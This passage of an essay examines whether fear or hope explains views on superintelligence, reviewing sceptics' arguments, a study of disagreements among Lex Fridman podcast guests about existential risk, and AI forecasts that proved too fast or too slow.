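The second premise is the most important, and Meikle's experiments give it little support. A change of half a point on a seven-point scale suggests that dislike has some influence, but it doesn't suggest that evidence has none. Many sceptics also give reasons that others can check.

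Winikoff, for example, argued that there may be an upper limit to intelligence, because physics and mathematics limit what any computer can do. He compared this with a skydiver, who stops accelerating when air resistance balances gravity. The limits are real, but they may lie far above human ability, just as a skydiver's top speed of about 200 kilometres an hour is much faster than anyone can run.

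Winikoff also wrote that experts generally did not believe in superintelligence. A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked researchers about the argument that technological progress would greatly accelerate if AI systems did nearly all research. The median respondent gave it a 41% to 60% chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate of the chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI was only 20%. So Winikoff was right that experts didn't expect a sudden explosion, but many of them took the possibility seriously.

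In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that no AI system had ever kept improving itself without people, and that human researchers had made every major breakthrough in AI design since 2023. METR has since studied Anthropic and attributed most of a recent acceleration there to AI's contribution to research, which weakens this argument. But speeding up human researchers is not the same as replacing them, so part of the argument still holds.

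El Louadi also claimed that research was producing diminishing returns. Annual spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is weak evidence, because gains on MMLU have to shrink as scores approach 100%. Kevin Kelly's claim that every mind must make trade-offs can be examined in the same way. We can assess each of these arguments without knowing how the sceptic felt.

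### The same argument against believers

The debunking argument is as strong against people who expect superintelligence as it is against sceptics. Someone with an incurable illness may believe superintelligence is coming because she hopes it will save her. A researcher who has spent fifteen years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would find it painful to conclude that there was never any danger. An executive can raise more money if investors think his company is about to build the most powerful technology in history.

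Some people may enjoy expecting disaster. Bratton suggests that predictions of doom appeal to people in the AI industry because they imply that those in charge of AI are very important. He also describes audiences who applaud the promise that AI will transform humanity, then applaud harder when the promise becomes a prediction of destruction. He gives no more evidence for these motives than for the grief of the sceptics.

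After his factual arguments, El Louadi similarly claims that fear of superintelligence serves mainly to distract the public from the power of large technology companies, and that a financial bubble has inflated it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this kind of argument in explicit premises and tests them one at a time. It finds no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the surge of investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check the reasoning without considering his employer. Even if fear of superintelligence does distract the public, the danger could still be real, since a real threat can distract people from other problems.

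There is as little direct evidence about the psychology of believers as there is about sceptics. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) reports that among 238 participants, those with stronger paranormal beliefs and a more positive attitude to AI were more inclined to believe fictitious AI predictions, but these predictions were about the participants' own behaviour, not superintelligence. Some people who worry about AI apply the same suspicion to themselves. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, discusses how these biases can affect theories about the danger.

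If the debunking argument succeeded against both sides, neither belief nor disbelief would be justified, and everyone would have to go back to the evidence about AI. People who use it against only one side need to show that the motives on that side are stronger, and nobody has measured this.

### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the reasons people give in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many scientists and technology executives. Their corpus covers 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises behind each one, and to supply premises that speakers had left unstated but that their arguments needed.

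Of these conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, and the researchers compared optimistic and pessimistic ones in pairs. When two conclusions contradicted each other, the researchers used the models to look for "root" disagreements, those that did not depend on any other disagreement. The table compares the kinds of premise in the arguments with the kinds of root disagreement. Disagreements about definitions make up the small remainder.

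| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems would contain the damage from bad ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | No complex software has stayed free of bugs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

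About two-thirds of the root disagreements were therefore about what will happen or what causes what. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems could protect people from a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems to modify themselves, and believes humanity would get no second chance after a serious failure.

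Values accounted for a larger share of the disagreements about AI companions, because speakers disputed whether a relationship with a machine could count as real. This suggests that the method can detect conflicts over values when speakers express them, although the sample for that topic was small.

Koçak and colleagues analyse only the reasoning that speakers express, and make no claims about their motives. A frightened guest and a calm one could give the same argument about gradual progress. The guests are also unrepresentative, since most are prominent people used to defending their opinions. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they did not check the later comparison of opposing arguments. The study does establish that these speakers disagree mainly about claims that research or events could test.

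Their motives might still influence which claims they accept. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, experts who wanted to develop more powerful AI as fast as possible had very different technical beliefs from those who wanted nobody ever to build AGI. Their beliefs may have determined what they wanted, or the other way around, and a survey taken at one time can't show which.

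### Forecasts that missed in both directions

If fear made people disbelieve in AI progress, their forecasts should tend to be too slow, and some have been. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, said in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute's panel includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Many of these people have professional reasons to welcome rapid progress, so fear is not an obvious explanation for their slow forecasts. They may have expected past rates of improvement to continue.

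Other predictions were premature. Turing expected that by 2000 educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but people who do so today may still be contradicted. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in late 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. No system met that standard across all cognitive tasks by then. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, a deadline that has not yet passed.

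A few famous mistakes can't show which error is more common, because people remember the predictions that make the best stories. Researchers would need to collect every dated forecast from a particular period, and they could score only those whose dates had passed. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that machine-learning researchers in late 2019 gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. It is too early to judge that forecast, and the researchers' feelings about AI won't determine whether it proves sensible.

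### When a motive is worth looking for

A psychological explanation becomes useful when a person's stated reasons fail and the belief remains. Suppose a critic says AI will never do original mathematics because it can only recombine what it has read. She names an unsolved problem and says she would change her mind if a machine solved it. A year later, one does. If she admits her mistake and becomes less sure about what else machines can't do, the evidence she has seen explains her opinion. If she calls the problem trivial and remains as confident as before, her stated reason no longer explains her belief, and it makes sense to look for a motive.

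A belief can rest on several reasons, so the critic need not change sides when one fails. She might also think that machines will run out of training data, and then she should only become less confident. Bratton describes a longer sequence in which a sceptic calls something impossible, then says it doesn't count, then predicts its collapse, and finally calls it bad for society. The last step need not be an evasion, since a technology can work well and still do harm. The same test applies to an enthusiast who predicted superintelligence by 2025 and now predicts it by 2028 with the same confidence.

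Finding the motive would explain why the critic or the enthusiast holds on to the belief, but it wouldn't show whether superintelligence is coming. It could also change how other people talk to them, since more evidence about AI is unlikely to persuade someone whose belief never depended on evidence. If that person is frightened, consolation, as Turing suggested, may do more good.
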